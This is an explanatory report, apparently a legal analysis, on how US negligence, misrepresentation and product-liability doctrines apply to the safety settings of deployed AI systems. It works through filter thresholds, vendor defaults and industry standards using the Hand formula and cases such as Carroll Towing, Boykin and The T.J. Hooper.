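# Standard of care for safety settings in deployed AI: when a filter or threshold choice becomes negligence or misrepresentation

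## What is a safety setting in an AI system, and which kinds of law can reach it?

A safety setting is a choice that controls how an AI system handles content or actions that could cause harm. In a company's chatbot, for example, these settings determine which subjects are off limits, how high a message must score before a filter blocks it, and whether staff are alerted when a user writes about suicide. If the company never considers these choices, the software runs on its defaults.

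Choices about safety settings become a legal matter when someone is hurt and argues that a careful company would have chosen differently, or when a company's description of its safety measures does not match how it ran them. Courts in the United States handle both kinds of complaint mainly with doctrines much older than AI.

In this report, the developer is the company that builds an AI model or system, and the deployer is the company or public body that puts it to use and chooses its settings. One company may be both. A guardrail is any mechanism that blocks, changes, flags or escalates an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for safety.

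### Kinds of setting

Many guardrails use a classifier, a separate model that scores each message for content such as hate speech or self-harm. The threshold is the score at or above which the system blocks the message, raises an alert or refers it to a person. Deployers usually choose from a vendor's short menu of strictness levels, each corresponding to a threshold, rather than entering a number themselves.

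A deployer also picks which categories the filter covers. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, part of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) manual, gives the example of a bank that blocks conversations about illegal investment advice. The deployer then chooses what happens after a detection. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guardrail can block the content, mask it (for personal data only) or merely detect it, which records the detection for the deployer but changes nothing for the user. AWS recommends the detect mode for testing a filter before launch. If a company forgot to switch from detecting to blocking, its filter would detect harmful content but still let it through to users.

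Safety settings also include rules for human review, which determine the score at which a case goes to a person, how quickly it goes, and what that person may do about it. An age gate is another setting. It sorts users by age, perhaps by asking for a birth date or checking a document, and gives minors a different product or none. System instructions, the text that a deployer places ahead of every conversation, are settings too. A model may fail to follow them, whereas a filter runs separately and applies its threshold to whatever the model has written. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes filters as "a guardrail, not an instruction" and advises deployers to use both.

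As a rough test, a setting is a safety setting if changing it would affect how often the system fails to prevent harm or how soon a person learns of that harm. Many settings, such as the maximum length of an answer, have little to do with safety.

### What three vendors offer

Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Google's *Safety settings* and AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describe the filter options these vendors offer deployers.

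| | Microsoft (Azure) | Google (Gemini API) | AWS (Bedrock Guardrails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the levels grade | Severity of the content | Probability that the content is unsafe | Confidence that the content is harmful |
| Strictest level | Low | Block most | High |
| Loosest active level | High | Block few | Low |
| Default | Medium | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later | No guardrail unless the customer builds one |
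| Who may loosen it | Any customer; switching off needs Microsoft's approval | Any developer who uses the service; some core protections stay on | The customer, unless its own head office has imposed a guardrail |

Microsoft's default filter blocks content that the classifier rates medium or high severity, in both the user's prompt and the model's answer, and allows low-severity content. Any customer can change that threshold. Only "managed customers" can apply for approval to turn the filter off, and Microsoft currently admits no new ones. Within a customer's organisation, only staff with an account-owner role or higher can edit guardrails. However, a programmer can name a different saved configuration in a single request, which overrides the deployment's setting for that request. The deployment's recorded setting may therefore differ from the one that applied to the conversation in which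 someone was harmed.

An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools, and its guardrail entirely replaces the guardrail of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent has violence detection on the user's message and the final answer but not on tool calls. Nothing then scans the tool calls for violence, even if the model's own guardrail is set to do so.

Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, which Google explains by the models' "inherent safety". The default used to be Block some, the middle level, for every category. A deployer who never changes the settings therefore now gets no adjustable filter instead of a medium one. The model's training still provides some protection, and Google always blocks certain material, such as content that endangers children.

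AWS customers build their own guardrail and specify it when they call the model. Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page from a cloud-management software vendor, reports that the AWS console defaults to Medium for five categories of harmful content and High for prompt attacks, which are attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. A large company can also make the choice for its departments. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* explains how a central account can impose a guardrail that member accounts cannot modify.

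The labels on filter settings can mislead. "High" is the strictest level at AWS but the loosest active one at Microsoft, where it means that only the most severe content triggers the filter. Microsoft's own documentation is inconsistent. Its how-to page correctly lists the configuration that filters low, medium and high content as the strictest, but its overview of guardrails labels the Low threshold "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", in a table whose own descriptions show the reverse. An engineer who relied on those labels to make a self-harm filter as strict as possible would pick the loosest level short of off. A lawyer will therefore want to know whether a bad setting was a deliberate choice or the result of a misreading.

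### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a harmless case that the system treats as dangerous, and a miss is a dangerous case that it treats as harmless. Every classifier produces both, because the scores of harmless and dangerous messages overlap. For example, a crime novelist and a would-be poisoner may ask much the same question.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an invented example, a filter screens 100,000 messages, 100 of them dangerous. At a loose threshold, it might catch 60 of the dangerous messages and stop 200 harmless ones. At a strict threshold, with the same classifier and the same scores, it might catch 95 and stop 5,000 harmless ones. The strict setting catches 35 more dangerous messages but raises 4,800 more false alarms. Only a better classifier, or more information about the user and the context, would reduce both errors together.

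The right threshold depends on the product's use and on what the score measures. Google suggests that a maker of video-game dialogue may accept more content rated as dangerous, while the maker of a homework helper for children would presumably accept less. Google's Gemini page also compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to be rated unsafe, but a reader may find the second more severe, and a filter that blocks by probability alone does not account for severity.

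Sometimes a message needs more than a choice between blocking and passing. Microsoft's sample texts for low-severity self-harm include a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default lets that message through to the model. A stricter filter would turn away someone asking for help. The case seems to call for a careful system instruction or a rule that brings in a human, and adjusting the filter's slider can't provide either.

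Error rates can also vary with the user's language. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for these categories in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others, so a filter set to the same level can miss more in Polish than in English. Microsoft also estimates that a guardrail adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay at each point where it scans.

### The legal routes

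Negligence is the broadest route. The injured person, or the family after a death, must sue and prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind the law compensates. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American law by default puts everyone under a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is how a reasonable person or company would act in the circumstances. In deciding whether a company met that standard, courts consider the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025).

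Causation may be the harder element to prove in a case about a safety setting. If a harmful answer scored so low that even the strictest level would have let it pass, the loose setting did not cause the injury, however careless the choice was. The parties need the scores to argue this either way, and whether the scores are available also depends on the configuration. Google's "Block none" setting blocks nothing but still returns ratings to the deployer's app, while "Off" returns no ratings. Misuse by a third party further complicates causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts tend to excuse a defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable, and that courts have sometimes interpreted "unforeseeable" broadly when liability seemed unfair.

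People injured by a defective product can sue under product liability law. They must show that the thing was a product, that its design, manufacture or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues regard this liability as a mixture, stricter in some states than in others and in places close to negligence, though people often call it "strict", meaning that the maker is liable even if it took every care. In 2024 they found that the few courts to have considered software mostly declined to treat it as a product unless it came inside a physical one.

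Scholars disagree about how well these old rules suit AI. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that they need refinement rather than replacement, and compares the difficulty of proving causation to that in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be certain what a different treatment would have done. An AI Frontiers article raises the concern that judges without technical expertise will shape the industry by accident. Herbosch's view seems more persuasive for safety settings, because people choose a threshold from a few options and a court can ask why the company made that choice. The usual objection to applying tort law to AI, that nobody can predict what a model will do, applies less to such a choice.

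A customer who bought a service because of a false statement about its safety can sue for misrepresentation and recover the loss, even without physical injury. This can apply even if a filter worked exactly as configured, when the company had described a stricter one. In a classic fraud claim, the customer must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement of fact and that the customer justifiably relied on it. For negligent misrepresentation, the customer must show carelessness instead of knowledge or recklessness. State consumer-protection statutes often relax these requirements to varying degrees.

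Public authorities can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces a statute that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Private citizens cannot sue under it. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, but it need not prove intent. To prove unfairness, it must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. State attorneys general bring similar cases under their own states' laws.

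Securities fraud law protects investors rather than users. People who bought or sold a company's securities can sue over a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would think important. They must prove scienter, which is an intent to deceive or a high degree of recklessness, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, can also sue and does not have to prove reliance or loss. A company may commit securities fraud by telling investors that a safety setting is strict when it knows otherwise, but not merely by choosing the setting carelessly.

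Several of these kinds of law can apply to the same event. After 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbot he had used. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, according to AI Frontiers.

### How far a case has got, and what that proves

A civil case opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states what happened and why the defendant is liable. The complaint doesn't prove these claims, which remain allegations unless a court finds them true. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old and to mental health harms.

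The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss (in California, a demurrer), which argues that the complaint states no valid claim even if every fact it alleges is true. In 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case, so her legal theories could go forward. Because the judge assumes the alleged facts are true at this stage, the ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective, that anyone had been careless, or that a different safeguard would have saved her son.

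The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This may be the most important stage in a dispute about settings, because it can bring out test results, logs and the emails in which staff argued about a threshold. If the important facts are undisputed, the judge can decide the case without a trial, by summary judgment. Otherwise a jury, or a judge sitting alone, decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not. A jury's verdict is a finding about one set of facts. The judge then enters a judgment, which binds the parties, and either side may appeal. The decisions that bind other judges are mostly the published opinions of appeal courts.

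Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that the rest can take years, sometimes decades. In a settlement, the defendant typically pays without admitting fault, and no court decides who was right. Government cases often end similarly, with a consent order that binds the company to new conduct but usually contains no admission of fault. A large payment may reflect strong evidence, or only the defendant's wish to avoid the cost and embarrassment of a trial. Most suits over AI systems have not reached judgment, so lawyers who advise on a threshold must rely largely on older cases about other dangerous things.

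## How does the negligence test apply to a threshold?

The best known of these older cases concerns a barge, the *Anna C*, that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. It was moored at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. After two men from a tug adjusted its lines, the lines gave way and all six barges drifted downriver. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man employed to look after it, had left the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

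In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (Second Circuit, 1947), a barge owner sought full compensation for a loss, and the tug companies replied that the owner's own carelessness had contributed to it. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L, a test lawyers call the Hand formula.

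Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that the danger was high because crews were constantly shifting barges in a crowded wartime harbor, and that the bargee had been away for twenty-one hours and had invented a story to explain his absence. The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. It did not decide whether one was also required at night. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

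Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts has much the same test. The Restatement is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow it. The test's primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions "to eliminate or reduce the risk of harm", according to the text in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, part of an online casebook.

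The words "or reduce" matter for filters because no filter catches everything. *Harmful Precautions* (Perry, 2023) gives the example of a $50 precaution that cuts the chance of a $1,000 loss from 10% to 6%. The precaution costs less than the whole expected loss of $100, but more than the $40 it saves.

In a negligence case, the plaintiff names a precaution that the defendant did not take. The court usually compares what the defendant did with what would have happened had it taken that precaution, rather than looking for the ideal level of care. Perry finds this description in the notes to the Restatement. In a case about a filter, the plaintiff therefore has to propose a particular setting, such as blocking self-harm content at medium severity instead of high.

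### The formula for a threshold

Let p be the share of conversations that are dangerous, L the average loss when the system misses one, and C the cost of one false alarm. Under the Hand formula, a deployer should move to a stricter setting as long as

(extra share of dangerous cases caught) × p × L > (extra share of harmless cases flagged) × (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected loss that the stricter setting prevents per conversation, and the right side is the burden it imposes. The factor (1 − p) is the share of conversations that are harmless, which is nearly all of them, and it appears because only harmless conversations can produce false alarms.

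Engineers often describe a classifier by its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of dangerous cases caught (vertical axis) against the share of harmless cases flagged (horizontal axis) as the threshold moves from loosest to strictest. The slope between two settings is the extra share caught divided by the extra share flagged. Rearranging the inequality shows that the stricter setting is worthwhile if that slope is greater than (1 − p)C / pL. The curve of a useful classifier typically starts steep and flattens out, so beyond some point the burden of further strictness exceeds the harm it prevents. That point comes sooner when the danger is rarer.

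In an invented example, 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are dangerous. A loose setting catches 70% of the dangerous ones and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A strict setting catches 90% of the dangerous ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Setting | Dangerous conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 |
| Loose | 70 | about 1,000 |
| Strict | 90 | about 10,000 |

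Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one catches 20 more dangerous conversations and adds about 9,000 false alarms, or 450 for each extra catch. If a false alarm costs $2, the stricter threshold lowers total cost only if a missed dangerous conversation costs more than about $900. At $10 per false alarm, that figure rises to about $4,500.

A miss usually costs nothing, because most dangerous conversations do not end in an injury. But if one miss in 10,000 leads to a loss of $13 million, the average miss costs $1,300. The deployer should then choose the strict setting if a false alarm costs less than about $2.90. A case about a death could therefore depend on whether interrupting a harmless conversation costs $2 or $10, and few companies are likely to have measured that.

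Suppose a deployer ran no filter and each false alarm costs $10. The loose setting would have cost about $10,000 and saved $91,000, so omitting it was plainly negligent. The strict setting would have cost about $100,000 and saved $117,000, which is also a net gain over no filter, but moving from loose to strict costs an extra $90,000 and saves only another $26,000.

Law and economics scholars want courts to compare step by step for this reason. Perry agrees, but reports that the Restatement's drafters thought courts do not normally do this. The difference could decide a case in which the plaintiff's injury came from one of the 20 conversations that only the strict setting would have caught. She can win if she may compare the strict setting with no filter. But if the court asks what a reasonable deployer would have done, the answer is the loose setting, which would also have missed her conversation.

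### Who pays for a false alarm

Hand seems to have had in mind only the burden on the defendant, and Perry finds that courts have nearly always followed him. Perry argues that this is a mistake, because precautions can hurt other people. In his example, a bus driver is taking medical staff to a hospital. Slowing down would cost the driver $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm, but the delay would cause patients $480 of harm. The usual test counts only the driver's $50, so it requires him to slow down, even though the total cost of $530 is more than the $500 saved.

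A filter has the same problem on a larger scale. When it blocks a harmless message, the company may lose very little, but the user may lose an answer she needed or her account. If the system refers cases to the police, an innocent person may have to explain herself to them. Perry would count all the harms that the defendant could reasonably foresee.

Courts have very occasionally done so, and one case was about a setting. In the Supreme Court of Louisiana's *Boykin v. Louisiana Transit Co., Inc.* (1998), a driver ran a red light and hit a woman who was crossing a four-lane highway to reach a bus stop. She blamed the state's transport department for the signal's timing. The signal had once stopped highway traffic for sixteen seconds in every cycle. Drivers complained about stopping when nobody was crossing, so the department installed a signal that turned red only when a car was waiting on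 the side street, and then for as little as eleven seconds. A pedestrian walking at normal speed needed twelve seconds to cross, plus time to react to the light.

The trial judge found the department 40% at fault, and the first appeal court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed. It weighed the probability and seriousness of the injury against the burden of precautions and "any adverse consequences of such precautions". Some 24,000 vehicles a day used that stretch of highway, and every needless stop risked a collision with a stopped car. Few pedestrians crossed there, and none had been hurt or had complained. A longer red light would have made a few people slightly safer but put many others at greater risk. One judge dissented, reasoning that the department had set the signal for smooth traffic without proper regard for pedestrians.

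This case is about as close to a threshold case as the older law gets, since a red light with nobody crossing is a false alarm. It helps deployers only up to a point, because the department could weigh collisions against other collisions, while a deployer whose false alarms merely irritate people has much less to weigh against the harm its filter misses.

Self-harm filters may be different. Perry describes a 2021 Israeli judgment about a patient who died by suicide in the yard of an open psychiatric ward. The patient's estate argued that the hospital should have supervised her more closely or cleared the yard of anything dangerous. The court found no negligence, because losing a peaceful outdoor space would have harmed the recovery of all the patients, including her. A deployer could similarly argue that a filter which cuts off everyone who mentions suicide harms the people it is meant to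 protect. The deployer would need evidence for this, but if it had that evidence, a price of $2 or $10 per false alarm would be far too low.

The people harmed by a filter's misses may never have used the product. For example, someone may lose her savings to a fraudster who wrote his messages with a chatbot. Her loss counts toward L like anyone else's, because the duty of care is not limited to customers. A customer might accept a looser filter in return for fewer refusals, but the fraud victim gets no benefit from it, which makes it harder for the deployer to justify that filter by its customers' convenience.

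### Numbers that nobody has

Hand himself doubted that anyone could do this calculation. *On Determining Negligence* (Gilles, 2001) quotes a 1949 opinion in which he wrote that the cost of care was the only factor anyone could ever estimate in figures, and that often even this was impossible. He thought statistics on the probability of an accident might help in theory, but they were never available.

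Unlike barge owners, deployers can count their alarms. Misses are harder to count because the system did not flag them, so someone has to read a sample of the conversations that passed. In the example above, the loose setting misses 30 conversations in a million, so a sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none of them. The chance that a miss leads to a death is even harder to estimate. Few companies could tell from their own experience whether it is one in 10,000 or one in 2,000, but at the higher rate the average miss costs $6,500, and the strict setting is worth its cost even when a false alarm costs $10.

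So the inequality will rarely produce a figure that a court can rely on. It is more useful for identifying which facts the answer depends on and for exposing bad arguments. For example, a company might defend a loose setting by pointing to the 9,000 extra false alarms a stricter one would cause. To establish the burden of the stricter setting, it must also show how much of a burden each false alarm would be.

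### Cheaper options than the strict setting

The plaintiff chooses which precaution to argue the defendant should have taken, so she does not have to propose the strict setting for every user. She can look for a less burdensome precaution, and with filters one often exists.

The deployer could keep the loose setting for blocking and have a person review the conversations that score between the two thresholds. At $1 per conversation, this would cost about $9,000. If the reviewer recognises all 20 dangerous ones, each extra catch costs about $450, well below the $1,300 that a miss costs on average. If the reviewer overlooks half of them, each catch costs about $900, which is still less than a miss. Review also has other drawbacks, such as the loss of privacy when staff read people's conversations, and these might change the result.

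The deployer could also apply the strict setting only to minors. Suppose that minors hold 100,000 of the million conversations but 40 of the 100 dangerous ones. The strict setting would then catch 8 more dangerous conversations among minors and add about 900 false alarms. At $10 per false alarm, each extra catch costs about $1,125. This is below $1,300, whereas the strict setting was not worth its cost for users as a whole at the same $10 per false alarm. The deployer would still have to identify minors, and checking ages costs money and turns some adults away.

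The department in *Boykin* also had such an option, because it could have installed a button for pedestrians to press. It decided against one because its studies showed little foot traffic and no earlier pedestrian accidents, and the Supreme Court of Louisiana accepted that. A deployer that compared two thresholds and never considered review or separate settings would have no such reason to offer.

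### What juries hear

Jurors seldom hear about this arithmetic. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, quotes the standard jury instructions in New York and California. New York's defines negligence as a failure to use the care that a reasonably prudent person would have used in the same circumstances. California's leaves the jury to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Neither mentions probability, loss or burden. Juries usually return a general verdict without reasons, so nobody learns how they reached it. Gilles concludes that juries largely determine what negligence means in practice, whatever appeal courts write about costs and benefits.

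The Hand formula affects cases mostly through judges' rulings. If the burden of a precaution clearly outweighed its benefit, a judge can end the case before the jury decides it or overturn the verdict afterwards. According to Grady, judges step in this way fairly often for defendants and hardly ever for plaintiffs. A deployer with good figures on burden and benefit may therefore win without persuading a jury, while a plaintiff with equally good figures will normally still have to persuade one.

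Grady also finds that juries routinely forgive ordinary lapses, such as a driver's failure to check a blind spot. A threshold seems harder to forgive because somebody chose it, or left it alone, and it went on operating for months. Jurors may also react badly to a company that put a written price on injuries.

### Is it right to weigh lives against convenience?

Gilles reported in 2001 that courts in a majority of states recognised this kind of balancing and that no American jurisdiction had explicitly rejected it. Scholars still disagree about whether courts should recognise it.

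*Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis and Tradeoffs* (Simons, 2008) sets out the arguments through examples, including one that the legal scholar Gregory Keating adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment has crushed a technician during a live World Cup broadcast watched by a billion people, and the only way to save his life is to interrupt the transmission for thirty minutes. The viewers' combined disappointment may well outweigh one life, yet it would be monstrous to let him die. Keating argues that this is because no amount of inconvenience, spread over many people, adds up to a death.

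The threshold inequality involves the kind of adding that Keating objects to. It weighs thousands of small annoyances against a small chance that someone dies, and with enough annoyances it favours the loose setting. Simons cites another problem, which Judge Richard Posner, a leading defender of the economic approach, acknowledged. If the aim is to maximise wealth, people may drive faster through poor neighbourhoods, because the victims there have lower incomes and their injuries cost less. By the same logic, an app whose users are poor could have a looser filter.

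Defenders of weighing convenience against lives cite an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more predictably lead to deaths that lower limits would prevent, mostly so that people can arrive a little sooner. Yet hardly anyone thinks we are obliged to drive more slowly. If convenience could never be weighed against a life, every deployer would have to use the strictest available filter, and many products would have to close.

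Simons rejects both extremes. He thinks the Hand test is flexible enough to include limits on adding up small benefits, or special weight for people who bear an unfair share of the risk. Gilles makes a related distinction between the facts of a case and how to value them. If a surgeon could have avoided a 1% chance that his patient would lose the use of a leg by ordering $1,000 of tests, we cannot say whether he was negligent until we decide how to compare money with a leg. Gilles lists five ways to make that comparison, including what people would pay to avoid the risk, what would maximise welfare, and the intuition of a prudent person. Courts that balance costs and benefits have not necessarily chosen any of them.

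Gilles's *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing* describes an alternative approach in English law, in which anyone who creates a substantial foreseeable risk is negligent, however difficult the precaution would have been. Under this approach, a deployer could not defend itself by showing how many false alarms the strict setting would cause.

How much Keating's objection matters for a threshold depends on what the false alarms do to people. The objection seems strong against a deployer that defends a loose setting by adding up many trivial irritations, since that is the step Keating rejects. It is much weaker if the strict setting would turn away people in crisis or get innocent users reported to the police, because there are then serious harms on both sides, and even someone who shares Keating's view has to compare them somehow.

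### Could the deployer have foreseen the harm?

A deployer has to take care only against risks it could reasonably foresee when it chose the setting. Zipursky (2009) finds that foreseeability plays a role in three parts of negligence law, namely duty, breach, and proximate cause (the limit on how far responsibility for a careless act extends). The Third Restatement removes it from duty (Steenson, 2023). This affects who decides whether a risk was foreseeable, because judges generally decide duty and juries generally decide breach.

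Two blood-bank cases show how far courts can differ. In the early 1980s there was no direct test for AIDS, but blood banks could have used a surrogate test, which looks for something infected donors often also have, such as signs of past hepatitis B. Like any filter, it would have missed some infected blood and rejected some safe blood. William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in August 1984. In *Snyder v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks* (1995), a New Jersey jury found the blood banks' trade association negligent for not recommending surrogate testing. The state's Supreme Court considered the harm very foreseeable. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2000), a California court considering the same association and period was not convinced by the New Jersey court's reasoning about foreseeability and held that the association owed the infected patient no duty.

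A court can excuse a defendant whose technology was too new for its failure to be foreseeable. Grady recounts an English case of 1856 in which a water company's hydrants failed in an exceptional frost and flooded a house. The court overturned the jury's verdict against the company because the system was so new that the company had no experience with it in such cold. AI companies may hope for similar treatment, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many of them have publicly acknowledged that people could seriously misuse their systems, which makes it harder to call that misuse unforeseeable later.

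The injury must also be of the kind that made the setting careless. In *Boykin*, the short red light mainly endangered pedestrians still in the last lane when the signal changed, but the car that hit the plaintiff came from the other direction and ran the red light as she started to cross. Similarly, a loose violence filter would not normally make a deployer liable for bad medical advice.

### Would the stricter setting have prevented the injury?

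*Carroll Towing*, usually remembered only for its formula, also addresses causation. The Second Circuit asked what would have happened if the bargee had been aboard. The barges would still have broken loose, because the two men who adjusted the lines would have ignored any protest from him. The owner therefore recovered in full for the collision damage. But the bargee would have found the leak and called the tugs, which had pumps. His absence therefore caused the sinking, and the owner had to share that loss.

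If the dangerous message's score fell between the two threshold settings, the stricter one would have caught it. The court in *Snyder* asked the equivalent question about the blood test. According to LexPlug's *Snyder v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks*, a brief summary of the case, the infected donor would probably have tested positive if the blood bank had used the surrogate test.

The plaintiff must then show what would have happened if the filter had blocked the message or raised an alarm. A user whose message is blocked may rephrase it or go to another chatbot. An alarm does no good if nobody reads it or the person who reads it can't act. *Boykin* shows how uncertain this can be. The trial judge found that a longer red light would have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court called the question arguably close and did not decide it, and two of its judges thought the driver who ran the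 light was the only cause.

If nobody saved the filter's score for the plaintiff's conversation, the plaintiff may have only statistics as evidence. In the invented example, the loose setting missed 30 dangerous conversations and the strict one would have caught 20 of them. There is a two in three chance that the plaintiff's was among those 20, so the strict setting would more likely than not have caught it. If the strict setting would have caught only 14 of the 30, the chance for each victim would be slightly under a half. On those figures alone, all 30 would lose, even if the court agreed that the loose setting was careless.

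## What do custom, vendor defaults, standards and statutes prove about reasonable care?

Fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, Learned Hand decided another case about tugs and barges. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast weather warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, so the owner could argue it had done no worse than much of the trade.

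In *The T.J. Hooper* (Second Circuit, 1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tug owner liable despite common practice in the trade. He accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but said a whole trade can be too slow to adopt useful new equipment. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) gives the usual reading of the case, that custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not define it. Courts take much the same view of most other things a deployer might cite to justify a setting.

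### What other companies do

Either side can use custom as evidence of whether care was reasonable. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (New York, 1982), the plaintiff showed that shatterproof glass had become common in shower doors, which helped the jury decide whether a landlord who kept ordinary glass had been careless. Similarly, if most companion chatbots alert staff when a user describes a suicide plan, a company whose chatbot doesn't can hardly argue that such alerts are impractical.

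A deployer will more often use custom as a defence, showing that competitors chose the same loose setting. Hurwitz and Lu explain why this may not persuade a court. Custom deserves respect because it reflects what a trade has learned from its accidents, and a new trade has not had time to learn much. A few firms may also set the practice for everyone else. If a thousand companies run a filter at Medium because Microsoft ships it at Medium, the shared setting reflects Microsoft's decision, and the companies may not have made one themselves.

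### What the vendor set or recommended

A vendor's default is good evidence that a setting was available and easy to use. It is weaker evidence that the setting was right, because the vendor chose it without knowing who the users would be. Google's adjustable filters, for example, are off by default for recent models. A company that left them off in a homework helper for children could truthfully say it used the default, but that would explain why the filters were off without showing that the choice was reasonable.

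A company that set a filter below the vendor's default is in a more awkward position, because somebody must have changed the setting and a jury will want to know why. There may be a good reason, as when a crisis-support service loosens a self-harm filter to avoid turning away the people it exists to help.

A vendor's recommendation can matter more than its default. Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, compares a photograph with a database of faces and gives each possible match a similarity score. The customer sets the lowest score it will accept, and the default was 80%. In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union used that default to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the service wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that 80% was the wrong setting for police work, for which it recommended 99%.

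The software did not force the police to follow this advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, told the news site Gizmodo in January 2019 that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold.

In face matching, a false alarm can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, so the careful setting is a high threshold, which produces fewer matches. Suppose the police arrested someone based on an 82% match and she sued. Amazon's advice would help her show that the police should have known such scores were unreliable for this purpose, and that they could have used a safer setting with almost no effort or expense. The police might reply that they treated every match only as a lead and that an officer checked it. This could be a good defence, because human review is a precaution, but they would need evidence that the officer did check.

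The vendor's advice would not bind them, however. The closest case in Hurwitz and Lu's survey is perhaps *Whyte v. Stanley Works* (Ohio, 2003), about a hammer. The defendant wanted to use an engineering standard on how people should use hammers to argue that the accident came from unforeseeable misuse. The court excluded the standard because jurors might have thought it governed the person using the hammer. A police force or company that has read a vendor's manual and configured the product is more likely than someone who has bought a hammer to have the advice used against it.

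### Technical standards in court

Hurwitz and Lu found that complying with an industry standard almost never wins the case for a defendant, and that failing to comply is rarely enough on its own for a plaintiff. This agrees with *The T.J. Hooper*. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance Co.* (2022), for instance, a federal court in Georgia let the jury consider international engineering standards as one factor, but would not instruct it that violating them was automatically a breach. The finding rests on 107 cases from a legal database with relevant discussion of industry standards, on products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets. The sample is not comprehensive. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the findings from an outline and case summaries, and Hurwitz then revised that draft, so a lawyer should check any case before relying on it.

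Whether a party can use a standard published after the events in dispute depends largely on what the party wants it to prove. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (Eighth Circuit, 2008), the plaintiffs could use a standard published after the defendant made its machine, because they offered it to show that a more stable design had been feasible. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (Mississippi, 2002), the court held that a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. If a standards body publishes a rule on self-harm alerts in 2027, the family of someone who died in 2026 could probably use it to show that such alerts were possible, but they would need other evidence that a careful deployer knew in 2026 that it should have them.

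The standard must also be written for someone in the defendant's position. Some courts have excluded workplace safety rules from cases against machine makers because those rules bind employers. A standard for training models is similarly weak evidence of what reasonable care required of a business that picked one of three strictness levels from a menu.

Many of the disputes in the survey were about expert witnesses. Courts have excluded experts who mentioned a standard without applying it to the facts. An expert who testifies that a deployer "followed NIST" should therefore expect to explain how following NIST led the deployer to the setting it chose.

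### The NIST framework and Choi's objection

The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the document American companies are most likely to cite. The framework contains no recommended thresholds. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) calls for "human judgment" in choosing both the metrics and their "precise threshold values".

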